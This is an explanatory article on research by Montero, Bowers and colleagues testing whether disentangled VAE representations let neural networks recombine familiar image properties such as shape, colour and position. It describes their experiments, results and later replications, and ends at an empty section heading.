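# Montero, Bowers and colleagues on disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation

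## Disentangled representations and the hope that they would allow recombination

Combinatorial generalisation, also called compositional generalisation, is the ability to understand and produce new combinations of familiar elements. For example, someone who has seen only blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether artificial neural networks have this ability and what they would need to acquire it. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers hoped that a network that stores shape, colour and position separately could combine them in new ways. A group at the University of Bristol then tested this idea. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that their models managed only the easiest recombinations, however well separated the properties were. In *Lost in Latent Space*,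 Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) looked inside the models to find out why.

The dispute goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They argued from what they called the systematicity of thought, which means that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think others with related content. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Classical theories explain this easily because they hold that thoughts have a syntax and parts that can be rearranged. A network might happen to support both thoughts, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

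Recombination thus became a test that posed a dilemma for connectionists. According to *Systematicity redux*, a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by building a symbol system out of units is no alternative to the classical view. Several early network models were claimed to escape this dilemma, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they did. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about thought in general, whereas later experiments applied the test to pictures, where an experimenter can list every element and decide which combinations a network receives.

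### How a variational autoencoder separates properties

Most of the models in this research are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images and rebuild them. For example, the input might be a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a square, stored as 4,096 numbers. The encoder, a neural network, turns these numbers into a mean and a variance for each of, say, ten latent variables. The model then draws one value for each latent variable from the bell curve with that mean and variance. These ten values are the compressed description of the picture and give its coordinates in the latent space. A second network, the decoder, turns them back into 4,096 pixels. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, without using labels for the shape or its position.

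The generative factors of a dataset are the properties that vary across its images, such as shape or position. In a disentangled representation, each latent variable encodes at most one of these factors. In an entangled representation, moving a square to the right might change six of ten latent variables, and rotating it might change the same six.

An ordinary VAE often entangles. The β-VAE, from a DeepMind group led by Irina Higgins, is an attempt to do better by changing one number in the quantity that training maximises:

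E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

Here x is the image and z the list of latent values. The first term measures how accurately the model rebuilds the image. It is high when the decoder, given latent values drawn from the encoder's bell curves, assigns a high probability to the original picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's bell curves for the image with a fixed standard, in which every latent variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the rest. For a single latent variable with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 for a latent variable that stays at mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the image, and about 3.8 for one that encodes a precise value, with mean 2 and variance 0.01. Encoding information about the image therefore carries a penalty,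 which β multiplies. With β at 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) explain why a larger β should separate the factors. They split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into two parts. The first is the amount of information that the latent values carry about the image. The second is the distance between the distribution of latent values across all images and the prior, whose dimensions are independent. A larger β penalises both. Penalising the second part makes the latent variables more independent of one another, which is desirable if the factors themselves vary independently. Penalising the first discards detail, so a strongly disentangled β-VAE tends to produce poorer images.

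Kim and Mnih's own model, FactorVAE, leaves β at 1 and adds a penalty, with weight γ, on the total correlation, which is the divergence between the joint distribution of the latent values and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Calculating this directly would take too much computation, so they estimate it with another network. They take the latent values for a batch of images and shuffle each latent variable separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between the variables. The network learns to tell the shuffled lists of values from the real ones, and the better it does this, the larger the penalty on the VAE. Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is not enough by itself, since latent variables that carry no information are also independent.

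The VAE objective does not in itself encourage disentangling, as Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. Suppose two latent variables track horizontal and vertical position, each with a standard bell curve. If you rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the two new variables are still independent and still follow standard bell curves, but each now mixes both factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues follow Michal Rolinek and colleagues in explaining why disentangling happens anyway. The encoder gives each latent variable its own separate variance. Combined with the KL term, this implementation detail forces the decoder into a form where, close to any given image, different latent variables change the picture in perpendicular directions. Disentanglement is therefore partly a by-product, and it can differ a good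 deal between two training runs with identical settings, so experimenters have to measure it each time.

### The D-score and the two datasets

Montero and colleagues at Bristol measured disentanglement with what they call the D-score, which Eastwood and Williams devised in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). The score runs from 0, fully mixed, to 1, fully separated.

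The calculation starts by passing the images through the encoder and recording their latent values. For each generative factor, one then fits a regression that predicts the factor's true value from the latent values. The Bristol papers use lasso regression, a linear method with a penalty that drives weak weights to zero. The absolute size of a weight indicates how much that latent variable matters for that factor. Next, for each latent variable, one divides its weights by their sum, so that they become proportions P₁ to P_K across the K factors. The latent variable's score is 1 minus the entropy of these proportions:

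D = 1 − H, where H = −Σ Pⱼ log_K Pⱼ

Entropy measures how evenly the proportions spread out. Taking logarithms to base K keeps it between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are five factors and a latent variable has 0.9 of its weight on shape and 0.1 on size. Its entropy is about 0.20, so it scores about 0.80. It would score 1 if all its weight were on shape, and 0 if its weight were spread equally over the five factors.

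The overall D-score is an average in which each latent variable counts in proportion to its total weight, so nearly idle ones have little effect on it. If the latent variable above has weights adding up to 1.0 and a nearly idle one has weights of 0.02 on every factor, the weighted average is about 0.73, whereas a plain average would be 0.40.

The D-score does not penalise duplication. Two latent variables that both track only horizontal position each get full marks, because Eastwood and Williams measure duplication separately, as completeness. The score also depends on the experimenter's list of factors. Duan and colleagues note that a model which separates colour into hue and saturation will lose marks if the list has red, green and blue. Montero and colleagues computed the score in 2021 from training images, so a high D-score describes how a model encodes combinations in its training data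 but does not show what it will do with new ones.

Because the calculation needs the true value of every factor, researchers in this field rely heavily on artificial images. The 2021 paper uses two standard datasets. dSprites contains 737,280 small images of a single white shape on a black background. Its five factors are shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. 3DShapes shows a coloured object in a room, and its six factors are floor hue, wall hue, object hue, object shape, object size and orientation (the angle of view). Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, report that it contains every combination of 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles, or 480,000 images. Because such a grid is complete, an experimenter can remove any block of combinations before training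 and know exactly what is missing.

### The hope, and the evidence for it before 2021

Watters and colleagues used a pink elephant to explain why disentangled representations might allow recombination. A representation that composes colour and object independently makes the animal trivial to imagine, while one that mixes the two may be unable to represent it. Duan and colleagues wrote that disentangled representations should reflect the compositional structure of the world, since words like "colour" and "size" refer to properties that can recombine. In their experiments on 5,400 trained models, they studied how to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels and did not test recombination.

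The most ambitious case was SCAN, the Symbol-Concept Association Network, from Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017). It has a β-VAE that learns from pictures of rooms containing one object, and a second network that links descriptions such as "white suitcase" to the β-VAE's latent variables. Once trained, SCAN can generate pictures from descriptions. When it was asked for a white suitcase in a room with a blue wall and a magenta floor, a combination absent from its training, most of the pictures it generated were right.

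Montero and colleagues objected in 2021 that it was unclear exactly what had been excluded from SCAN's training and what part disentanglement had played. Neither objection is entirely fair. Higgins and colleagues state that they withheld 300 combinations of all four factors, though not how they chose them. With 16 colours each for wall, floor and object, and three objects, there were 12,288 combinations, so they withheld about 2.4 per cent. But in the suitcase example, the β-VAE's training images already included white suitcases in front of blue walls, and only the addition of the magenta floor was new. A model could do fairly well on such a test by staying close to its training images.

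On the second point, Higgins and colleagues did vary disentanglement. They trained versions of SCAN on more entangled β-VAEs and had a classifier check whether the pictures matched the descriptions:

| β of the visual model | Accuracy, trained descriptions | Accuracy, held-out descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 53 (SCAN) | 0.82 | 0.79 |

This supports the hope that disentanglement allows recombination. The most disentangled version lost almost nothing on held-out descriptions, while the versions with β at 1 and 20 lost more than 0.2. But the entangled versions were also worse on descriptions they had trained on, which suggests that they had trouble learning what the words meant. We can't tell from this comparison whether their larger losses came from that trouble or from a failure to recombine.

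Watters and colleagues withheld a larger share, a quarter of the range of a dataset with two factors. In one experiment, the images showed a circle at varying horizontal and vertical positions, and the model trained without any circles in the middle. They compared a standard decoder with their own design, which copies the latent values to every location in the image and attaches the location's coordinates. With the new decoder, the encoder placed the unseen central circles almost exactly where they belonged in latent space. With the standard one, the latent space was badly tangled. The result is striking, but the dataset had a single shape and only its position varied, so the model never had to generalise across different kinds of property. The two models differed in architecture as well as in disentanglement.

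Montero and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Babak Esmaeili and colleagues, whose model reconstructed handwritten digits in styles missing from its training, such as a thick 7. Esmaeili and colleagues partly credited the model's disentanglement, but they did not compare it with an entangled model, which might have done equally well. In 2018, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues had found that VAEs handle simple recombinations but struggle with harder ones, though they did not examine disentanglement.

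### What Bowers brought to the question

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol and the senior author of the 2021 paper, came to the problem through research on human memory. With Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis, he had asked why some neurons in the cortex respond to one thing and almost nothing else. They proposed that such selectivity helps a network hold several items at once. Suppose one word activates units 1 and 2, another 3 and 4, a third 1 and 3, and a fourth 2 and 4. The first two words together activate all four units, but so do the last two, so you can't tell from the activity which pair is present. This is called the superposition catastrophe. Giving each word its own unit removes the ambiguity. Bowers suggested to the University of Bristol's news service that the cortex may learn such selective codes because short-term memory needs them.

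The follow-up study *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015; printed in *Cognition* in 2016) linked selectivity to generalisation. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step while carrying its state forward, had to recall lists of words, some of them new to it. According to Montero and colleagues, it succeeded only when it had learned highly selective units, each responding to a single letter. Such a unit is close to a disentangled latent variable, so the result supported the hope that disentanglement would allow recombination. However, a 2020 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, on languages that networks invent to communicate, found that entangled and disentangled codes generalised alike when the training data was rich enough. Neither study used images, and Montero and colleagues knew of no other work on whether learned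 disentanglement matters for combinatorial generalisation.

Bowers was meanwhile looking for other ways to help networks generalise. In 2020 he and Vankov reported that training networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalisation, a remedy that changes the learning objective. The same year he and Jeff Mitchell examined the symmetry of convolutions, which apply one small filter at every position of an image, as a mechanism for systematic generalisation. From 2017 he also led a five-year project, "Generalisation in Mind and Machine", which compared how people and artificial networks generalise. Its European Research Council grant paid for the experiments with Montero.

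## The 2021 experiments: does more disentanglement bring better recombination?

Montero and colleagues varied how well the models separated the generative factors and how much recombination each test required. For each test, they removed a block of images from a dataset, trained models on the rest, and then had the models reconstruct the missing images. If disentanglement helps, models with higher D-scores should reconstruct those images better.

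### Three tests of increasing difficulty

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. We can use these numbers to calculate how much each test withholds.

Recombination-to-element withholds one narrow combination of values across all the factors. Montero and colleagues divided the range of each of the five factors into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cells, and removed the cell containing small ellipses at the bottom right, rotated by between 120 and 240 degrees. This is about 0.4 per cent of the dataset, or roughly 3,000 images. The training set still contains ellipses in that corner at other sizes and angles, and squares and hearts there at the same size and angle. Elsewhere the paper describes the missing ellipses as large and rotated by less than 120 degrees, but that would remove about the same share.

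Recombination-to-range withholds every image that combines certain values of some factors, whatever the values of the rest. In the main version, the training set has no squares in the right half of the image. Squares make up a third of the dataset and half of them are on the right, so the test withholds a sixth of the images, or 122,880. The training set still has squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on the right, so it includes both the shape and the positions, but never together.

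The team reported very similar results when they withheld large squares or squares rotated by more than 90 degrees. The rotation result is puzzling because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so nearly every withheld picture had a close match in the training set and should have been easy.

The extrapolation tests leave some factor values out of training altogether. Montero and colleagues removed every shape to the right of a cutoff, which in their main results is the midpoint, so half the dataset is gone. They don't count this as combinatorial generalisation, because a model trained without any shapes on the right has no familiar element to recombine. They also accept that compositional representations may not be enough for extrapolation.

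The tests on 3DShapes follow the same plan:

| Test | Withheld from dSprites | Share | Withheld from 3DShapes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Small ellipses at bottom right, rotated 120–240° | About 1/243 | Cylinders of one size at one angle, with floor, wall and object hues all in the upper half of the range | About 1/3,840 |
| Recombination-to-range | Squares on the right | 1/6 | Oblong objects in hues from cyan to magenta | 1/8 |
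| Extrapolation | Everything on the right | 1/2 | Floors with hues in the upper half of the range | 1/2 |

### Six models and a decoder with perfect input

Montero and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with γ at 20, 50 and 100. On the full dSprites dataset, they had also tried β at 4, which disentangled very little, and β at 16, which produced poor images. They trained each model from three random starting points and reported only the most disentangled run. This tests disentanglement under the most favourable conditions, but readers can't see how much the results vary between runs.

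None of these models disentangled the factors perfectly, so the remaining entanglement could explain any failure. To rule this out, the team built a ground-truth decoder, which has no encoder and receives the true factor values as input. To draw a square on the right, for example, it gets the correct values for shape, size, orientation and position.

Such a model can fail because its decoder is a very flexible function from a few numbers to thousands of pixels, and training determines its output only for the combinations in the training set. The value for "square" therefore need not have the same effect on the right of the image as on the left.

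### All models passed the easiest test and failed the others

On both datasets, all the models, including the most entangled, passed recombination-to-element. Entangled models even tended to produce better images, since the β-VAE with β at 12 often generated circles instead of small ellipses. All the models failed recombination-to-range and extrapolation. Montero and colleagues found no relation between a model's D-score and how well it generalised.

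Disentanglement did affect the kind of mistake the models made. When the training images had no squares on the right side, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place. More disentangled models drew a clear but wrong shape, the one most similar in pixels to a square among those that had appeared there in training. On 3DShapes, models also replaced the missing pairing of colour and shape with a familiar one. In the extrapolation test on dSprites, they drew shapes near the middle of the image, which was as far right as any shape had appeared in training.

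The harder tests had less effect on the ground-truth decoder's average error, but its images still lacked the withheld combination. Error was measured by negative log-likelihood, which is low when the decoder assigns a high probability to the correct picture. This measure can be misleading. Suppose the correct picture is a square 16 pixels wide and a model draws a circle of the same width in the same place. The two differ in about 55 of the image's 4,096 pixels, so the model gets nearly 99 per cent of the pixels right despite drawing the wrong shape.

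The measure can also favour a vague answer. If one model draws a blob and gives each of those 55 pixels a 50 per cent chance of being white, the pixels add 55 × ln 2, or about 38, to the error. If another model confidently draws the circle and gives the correct colour only a 1 per cent chance at each pixel, they add about 253. Neither model has drawn a square, but the first has a much lower error. Average error can't show whether a model has recombined shape and position.

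Montero and colleagues judged this by looking at the images, which were the right evidence to use. But they present only examples. With a count of how often each model drew the correct shape, readers could have seen small differences between the models.

### A task that requires recombination

The models may have failed because training them to rebuild images does little to teach them to recombine image properties. Montero and colleagues therefore designed the composition task, in which a model receives two images and an instruction naming one generative factor. It must redraw the first image with that property taken from the second. Given a small heart on the left, a large ellipse on the right and the instruction "shape", it should draw a small ellipse on the left. During training, the correct answer was never one of the withheld combinations.

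The model uses one encoder for both images and combines their latent values before decoding them. The version that worked best uses a linear combination:

h = W₁[z₁; a] + W₂[z₂; a]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the latent values of the two images, a is the instruction, the square brackets join two lists into one, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The result, h, is a new list of ten latent values. The instruction only adds a fixed amount to h, so the decoder has to do part of the choosing between the two images.

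The team trained a separate model for each test:

| Test | D-score | Error on training images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The task itself encouraged disentanglement. These models reached high D-scores with β set to 1, as in an ordinary VAE, and could not solve the task with higher values. In their conference slides, Montero and colleagues concluded that one can obtain high disentanglement "by training a model to manipulate the world".

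This did not help with the harder tests. The error on withheld images was about seven times the training error for recombination-to-range and about 600 times for extrapolation. The models again confused shapes when given new combinations. They mostly succeeded on recombination-to-element. Their error there was even lower than in training, perhaps because the withheld ellipses were small, so there was little outline to get wrong.

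The ground-truth decoder is stronger evidence about disentanglement than the table, because its input was perfectly disentangled in every test. In the table, the recombination-to-range model had the lowest D-score and the highest training error, so its failure might partly reflect poorer learning. But the extrapolation model did far worse despite its higher D-score of 0.82.

### Interpolation, and two explanations

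Montero and colleagues concluded that the models were interpolating, meaning that they handled new images through their overall similarity to familiar ones. Interpolation is enough for recombination-to-element, because every missing ellipse has close neighbours in the training set that differ in only one property. It is less useful when the training set has no squares on one side of the image.

A result on 3DShapes supports this reading. The models had seen oblong objects in green but not in cyan or magenta. They sometimes reconstructed the unseen combinations, but did better on cyan, which is close to green, than on magenta. A model that stored colour and shape separately and could freely combine them should have managed both equally well.

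The tests differ in how much data they withhold, as well as in kind. On dSprites, recombination-to-range withholds about 40 times as many images as recombination-to-element. Montero and colleagues note that recombination-to-range covers a series of conditions whose difficulty depends on how many factors the withheld combination fixes. They did not test the intermediate conditions, so their results don't show at what point the models begin to fail.

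Montero and colleagues offer two explanations for why disentanglement did not help more. The first is that disentanglement is necessary but not sufficient for recombination. A model would also need a mechanism for binding the separate properties, so that "square" and "right" belong to the same object while each keeps its own meaning. John Hummel made this point about connectionist models in 2000.

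Researchers are still pursuing this idea. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) uses structures that bind roles, such as colour and shape, to fillers, such as yellow and triangle. A query can then find the object whose colour is yellow and retrieve its shape. The paper describes the relationship between disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation as still unclear.

The second explanation is that disentanglement may not be necessary if the training environment is rich enough. Chaabouni's work on invented languages had suggested this, as had experiments by Felix Hill and colleagues with an agent in a simulated environment. The 2021 experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because none of the models had a dedicated binding mechanism and the team did not test whether a more varied dataset would help with the same missing combination.

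### Independent checks

A few months later, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) published the most extensive check, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches: four disentanglement methods, ten networks trained directly on labelled images, and three networks first trained on large collections of photographs. The models had to predict the value of each generative factor in an image rather than draw one. For the disentanglement methods, a small network learned to predict the factors from the latent values.

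Schott and colleagues' composition test is much harder than recombination-to-range. On dSprites, the training set contained only shapes near one horizontal edge, near one vertical edge or in one of the first four orientations. These made up about 26 per cent of the images, and the models were tested on the rest. They never withheld combinations involving shape, because shapes have no natural order.

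They scored the models by R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the factor. A perfect model scores 100 per cent, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | dSprites, random test images | dSprites, composition | dSprites with rotations under 90°, composition | 3DShapes, composition | MPI3D, composition |
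|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 78.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 99.6 | −6.2 |
| SlowVAE | 86.7 | 20.7 | 58.9 | 97.2 | −16.6 |
| Standard convolutional network | 82.3 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 34.7 |
| CoordConv | 94.7 | 67.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 27.7 |
| DenseNet | 92.2 | 65.4 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 44.0 |

SlowVAE is a disentanglement method that learns from pairs of similar images. The last three models were trained on labels. MPI3D consists of photographs of objects on a robotic arm.

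The β-VAE's collapse on dSprites agrees with the Bristol results, but not every network failed. CoordConv, a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel, scored 99.1 in the column with rotations under 90 degrees. That limit removes the ambiguity of squares, which look the same after a quarter turn. So at least some networks can recombine position and orientation when they train on labels and only have to report the factors.

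The near-perfect scores on 3DShapes also do not necessarily contradict Montero and colleagues, whose models failed on withheld pairings of colour and shape. Schott and colleagues never withheld such a pairing. They also suggest that the dataset is easy because the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot.

The two studies disagree more directly about disentanglement itself. Schott and colleagues used the same measure as the D-score and found a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and performance, although it varied by dataset and test. But the disentanglement methods did worse overall than the networks trained on labels. When Schott and colleagues replaced the latent values with the true factor values, the small network that read them scored above 99 per cent on every test.

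The ground-truth decoder also had perfect input, but its task was different and it failed. A network can report the factors from a perfect code by copying its input, whereas to draw the image it must learn how shape, size and position together produce pixels. A well-separated code may therefore help a model recognise new combinations without enabling it to draw them.

Schott and colleagues also object that Montero and colleagues relied on unsupervised disentanglement, which theorists have shown to be impossible without further assumptions. This objection applies to the six VAEs but not to the ground-truth decoder, because it did not have to learn a disentangled code.

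Another possible worry is that the Bristol team chose the missing combinations by hand. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), Xu and colleagues used random splits instead and also found no correlation, or even a negative one, between disentanglement in VAEs and combinatorial generalisation.

The closest replication is Tonnaer's (2023) doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*. Tonnaer ran almost the same three tests on dSprites and 3DShapes with seven models. Six were more familiar types of VAE. The seventh, LSBD-VAE, follows a stricter definition of disentanglement, in which each kind of change in the world corresponds to a fixed linear operation on its own part of the latent space. For example, rotating an object by 30 degrees would always turn the same pair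 of latent values by the same angle. This should make generalisation easier because the operation is the same whatever the other factors are.

Tonnaer confirmed the 2021 findings on both datasets, and generalisation again seemed largely independent of disentanglement. Tonnaer reports that, judged by likelihood, recombination-to-range worked "to a lesser extent" than recombination-to-element. But the LSBD-VAE images Tonnaer shows are clear failures. The model drew the missing squares in the correct position but with the wrong shape, and it mostly drew oblong objects in unseen colours as spheres of the correct colour. Tonnaer attributes the model's success on recombination-to-element mostly to good interpolation.

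Tonnaer also used two simpler datasets, Square and Arrow, with two factors each, and withheld between an eighth and seven-eighths of the combinations. The models' likelihood scores got worse as more combinations were withheld. Yet Tonnaer found that LSBD-VAE's encoder still represented the structure of the data quite well, including the unseen combinations, when up to half the combinations were missing. Tonnaer did not make this measurement on dSprites or 3DShapes, because some of their factors, such as shape, don't correspond to a clear symmetry.

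## The 2022 experiments: where recombination fails, and when it succeeds

When a model should draw a square on the right but draws an ellipse instead, the mistake could come from the encoder or the decoder. Montero and colleagues call it an encoder error when the encoder gives the picture the wrong latent values, such as those of an ellipse. In a decoder error, the values for "square" and "right" are correct, but the decoder can't draw the combination because it has never received those values together.

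Earlier evidence suggested that the decoder was at fault. The ground-truth decoder of 2021 had failed on perfect input, while the encoder in Watters and colleagues' experiment had placed unseen circles almost exactly in the right place. If the decoder were the only weak part, encoders could already recombine properties, and the hope for disentanglement would be half right. In 2022 the Bristol team therefore examined the latent values directly.

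### A task that forces the factors apart

To detect an encoder error, one has to know which latent values a picture should have, even though the model has never seen it. This is practical only if each factor has its own latent variable. β-VAEs and FactorVAEs rarely separate factors that well, so Montero and colleagues returned to the composition task, in which a model redraws one image with a single property taken from another. They changed the way the model combines the two images:

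z_out = z_og ⊙ (1 − c) + z_trans ⊙ c

Here z_og holds the latent values of the original image, z_trans holds those of the image that supplies the new property, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The list c contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each latent variable. The model keeps the original value where the weight is 0 and takes the other image's value where it is 1.

In the fixed version of the task, c comes straight from the instruction. For "shape", it is 1 for one latent variable and 0 for the other nine, so the model copies one value from the second image. The new picture would have the wrong shape if that value held only part of the information about shape, and the shape would move if the value also held information about position. Training therefore pushes each factor into its own latent variable. In the learned version, a small trained layer calculates c from the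 instruction and both lists of latent values. Montero and colleagues also tried a linear combination, like the one that had worked best in 2021, but it disentangled poorly in preliminary tests.

The model also had to reconstruct both input images, so its encoder and decoder formed an ordinary autoencoder that the team could test on any single image.

The team trained VAEs and Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs). A VAE pulls each image's latent distribution towards the same standard bell curve. A WAE only requires the latent values of all images together to follow that curve, so each image can keep a more precise position. On MPI3D, the robotic-arm dataset, only the WAEs learned the composition task.

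The VAEs use cross-entropy loss and the WAEs use squared error, so their losses are not comparable. Cross-entropy also has a different minimum for each dataset. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the model predicts it exactly. This is why VAEs have a training loss of about 8 on the black-and-white dSprites images but about 3,460 on the coloured 3DShapes images. The useful comparison is between each model's training loss and its loss on withheld images.

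### Encoders misplace the missing combinations

The main tests were all recombination-to-range tests. Montero and colleagues reused the 2021 tests on dSprites, which withheld squares on the right, and on 3DShapes, which withheld oblong objects (now called pills) in half of the colours. For MPI3D, they withheld cylinders at half of the arm's positions along one axis.

On dSprites, a VAE with fixed weights reached a D-score of almost exactly 1, but its loss rose from 7.5 in training to 367 on the withheld squares, so even near-perfect disentanglement did not solve the problem. A VAE with learned weights had a lower D-score, 0.88, and its loss rose less, from 8.4 to 183. The difference doesn't establish that disentanglement does harm, because cross-entropy penalises a clear but wrong shape more than a vague one. The paper's count of 57 models also works out at about one run per setting, so the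 figures don't show how much results vary between runs.

The team matched each factor with the latent variable that best predicted it and plotted the latent variables in pairs. In a highly disentangled model, the training images form a grid, with a row for each shape and a column for each position. If the encoder could recombine properties, the withheld squares would fill the gap at the end of the row for squares. Instead, they spread out and drifted towards shapes that had appeared on the right in training. The same happened to the pills in 3DShapes. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller but consistent for arm positions far from those in training.

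The reconstructions fit this pattern. As in 2021, models usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, and on MPI3D they replaced cylinders with pyramids. So the encoders did make errors, which the near-perfect grid for familiar images did not reveal.

### Ruling out other causes

An encoder and decoder are trained together, so a poor decoder might have harmed the encoder's training. To test this, the team trained a complete model on every dSprites image, including squares on the right, and froze its decoder. They then attached a new encoder and trained it without those squares. The decoder could draw a square anywhere if given the right latent values, but the new encoder still misplaced the withheld squares, and most of the reconstructions were wrong. Together with the 2021 results, this means that encoders and decoders can each fail independently.

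In another test, the team removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factor values. The output was disentangled by design, since each number had to match one factor, but for withheld combinations it again shifted towards combinations seen in training. This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores of some of Schott and colleagues' networks, because their tests never withheld combinations involving shape. Those networks were also more elaborate than the plain convolutional encoders in the Bristol test, so a different encoder might have done better.

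Removing squares from one side also reduces the total number of squares in the dataset. The team rebalanced the datasets so that every shape appeared equally often, but the models still failed.

Shape might be difficult because it comes in separate categories, whereas a standard latent variable is continuous. CascadeVAE, which has both discrete and continuous latent variables, also failed on dSprites, sometimes drawing hearts instead of squares, but this is weak evidence because the model had not disentangled the factors well. LieGroupVAE was a better test of whether a richer latent space would help. It gives each factor its own ten-dimensional space and models changes in the factor as operations on that space. It reached D-scores of about 0.9 but also failed on the squares and the pills.

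The last alternative was the spatial broadcast decoder, the design with which Watters and colleagues had achieved their success. Montero and colleagues repeated that experiment on a similar dataset, Circles. They then made a dataset called Simple, which has squares and triangles, and withheld just one of the two shapes from the same region:

| Dataset | Missing region | Training loss | Loss on withheld images |
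|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Middle | 116 | 158 |
| Simple | Middle | 130 | 268 |
| Circles | Top right corner | 114 | 4,313 |
| Simple | Top right corner | 129 | 524 |

The model handled the gap in the middle when there was only one shape, and its encoder placed the unseen circles correctly, but it failed with two shapes. Even with one shape, it failed on the missing corner, as Watters and colleagues' model had, because a corner has positions from the training data on only two sides.

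The amount of missing data can't explain the difference in results when the gap is in the middle. The gap covers 30 per cent of the range on each axis, or about 9 per cent of the circle images. In Simple, it affects only one of the two shapes, so the model failed there with about half the share of images missing.

### Factors that share pixels

All the failures on the three main datasets involved an object's shape together with its position or colour. Montero and colleagues proposed that success depends on whether the withheld factors interact, meaning that they jointly determine the same pixels.

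Floor colour and wall colour in 3DShapes do not interact. A floor pixel depends on the floor colour and a wall pixel depends on the wall colour, so a model can learn two separate rules and apply both to a new pair of colours.

Shape and position interact. Suppose a square and a circle are both 16 pixels wide, and a pixel is 7 to the right of the centre and 7 above it. The pixel lies inside the square but outside the circle. If both shapes move 4 pixels to the right, the pixel is only 3 to the right of the centre and lies inside both. The movement turns the pixel from black to white in the picture of the circle, but leaves it white in the picture of the square. A model can't learn what "further right" does to a pixel without taking the shape into account.

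To test the idea, the team withheld combinations that don't interact. In 3DShapes, the training set had no floors from the first quarter of the colour range with walls from the last quarter. In MPI3D, it had no cylinders or spheres against a salmon background. Each cell below gives the loss in training and then on withheld images:

| Dataset and model | Interacting factors | Non-interacting factors |
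|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, WAE, learned weights | 5.9 → 214.4 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| 3DShapes, WAE, fixed weights | 7.5 → 224.2 | 5.9 → 32.9 |
| 3DShapes, VAE, learned weights | 3,459 → 5,051 | 3,467 → 3,499 |
| MPI3D, WAE, learned weights | 2.1 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 2.3 |
| MPI3D, WAE, fixed weights | 1.6 → 5.2 | 1.7 → 2.5 |

The contrast is very large on 3DShapes. In the non-interacting tests, the encoders also mapped the new combinations to the correct places in latent space. LieGroupVAE likewise succeeded with floors and walls and failed with pills. The abstract of the 2022 paper seems to link success to combinations involving an object's shape, but the experiments show the reverse.

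The contrast is smaller on MPI3D, but the models succeeded there even though the withheld combinations included shape, so shape is not an obstacle in every pairing. The comparison on 3DShapes is less clean because, judging by the colour ranges, the floor-and-wall test withheld about a sixteenth of the images and the pill test about an eighth, which may explain some of the difference in results. Success was also a matter of degree, since the loss of the WAE with fixed weights was more than five times as high on new floor and wall pairings as on the training data.

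Montero and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the models find factors that stay constant across the training images and associate patterns of pixels with them, without learning how the factors act together to produce an image. Association is enough for floors and walls. But to handle a square in a new place, a model would need something like a causal model of how shape and position create the picture, and its encoder would need to run that process in reverse.

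This fits the failures well, but interaction alone doesn't predict failure. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions also determine the same pixels, yet the spatial broadcast decoder handled a gap in the middle of the range of positions. Montero and colleagues account for this by saying that models can also succeed when a test withholds too little. The earlier evidence of interpolation makes that reasonable, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can dismiss a success with interacting factors as the result of an easy test. The team also didn't build a model with the missing causal knowledge and show that it succeeds.

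### How a decoder loses the separation

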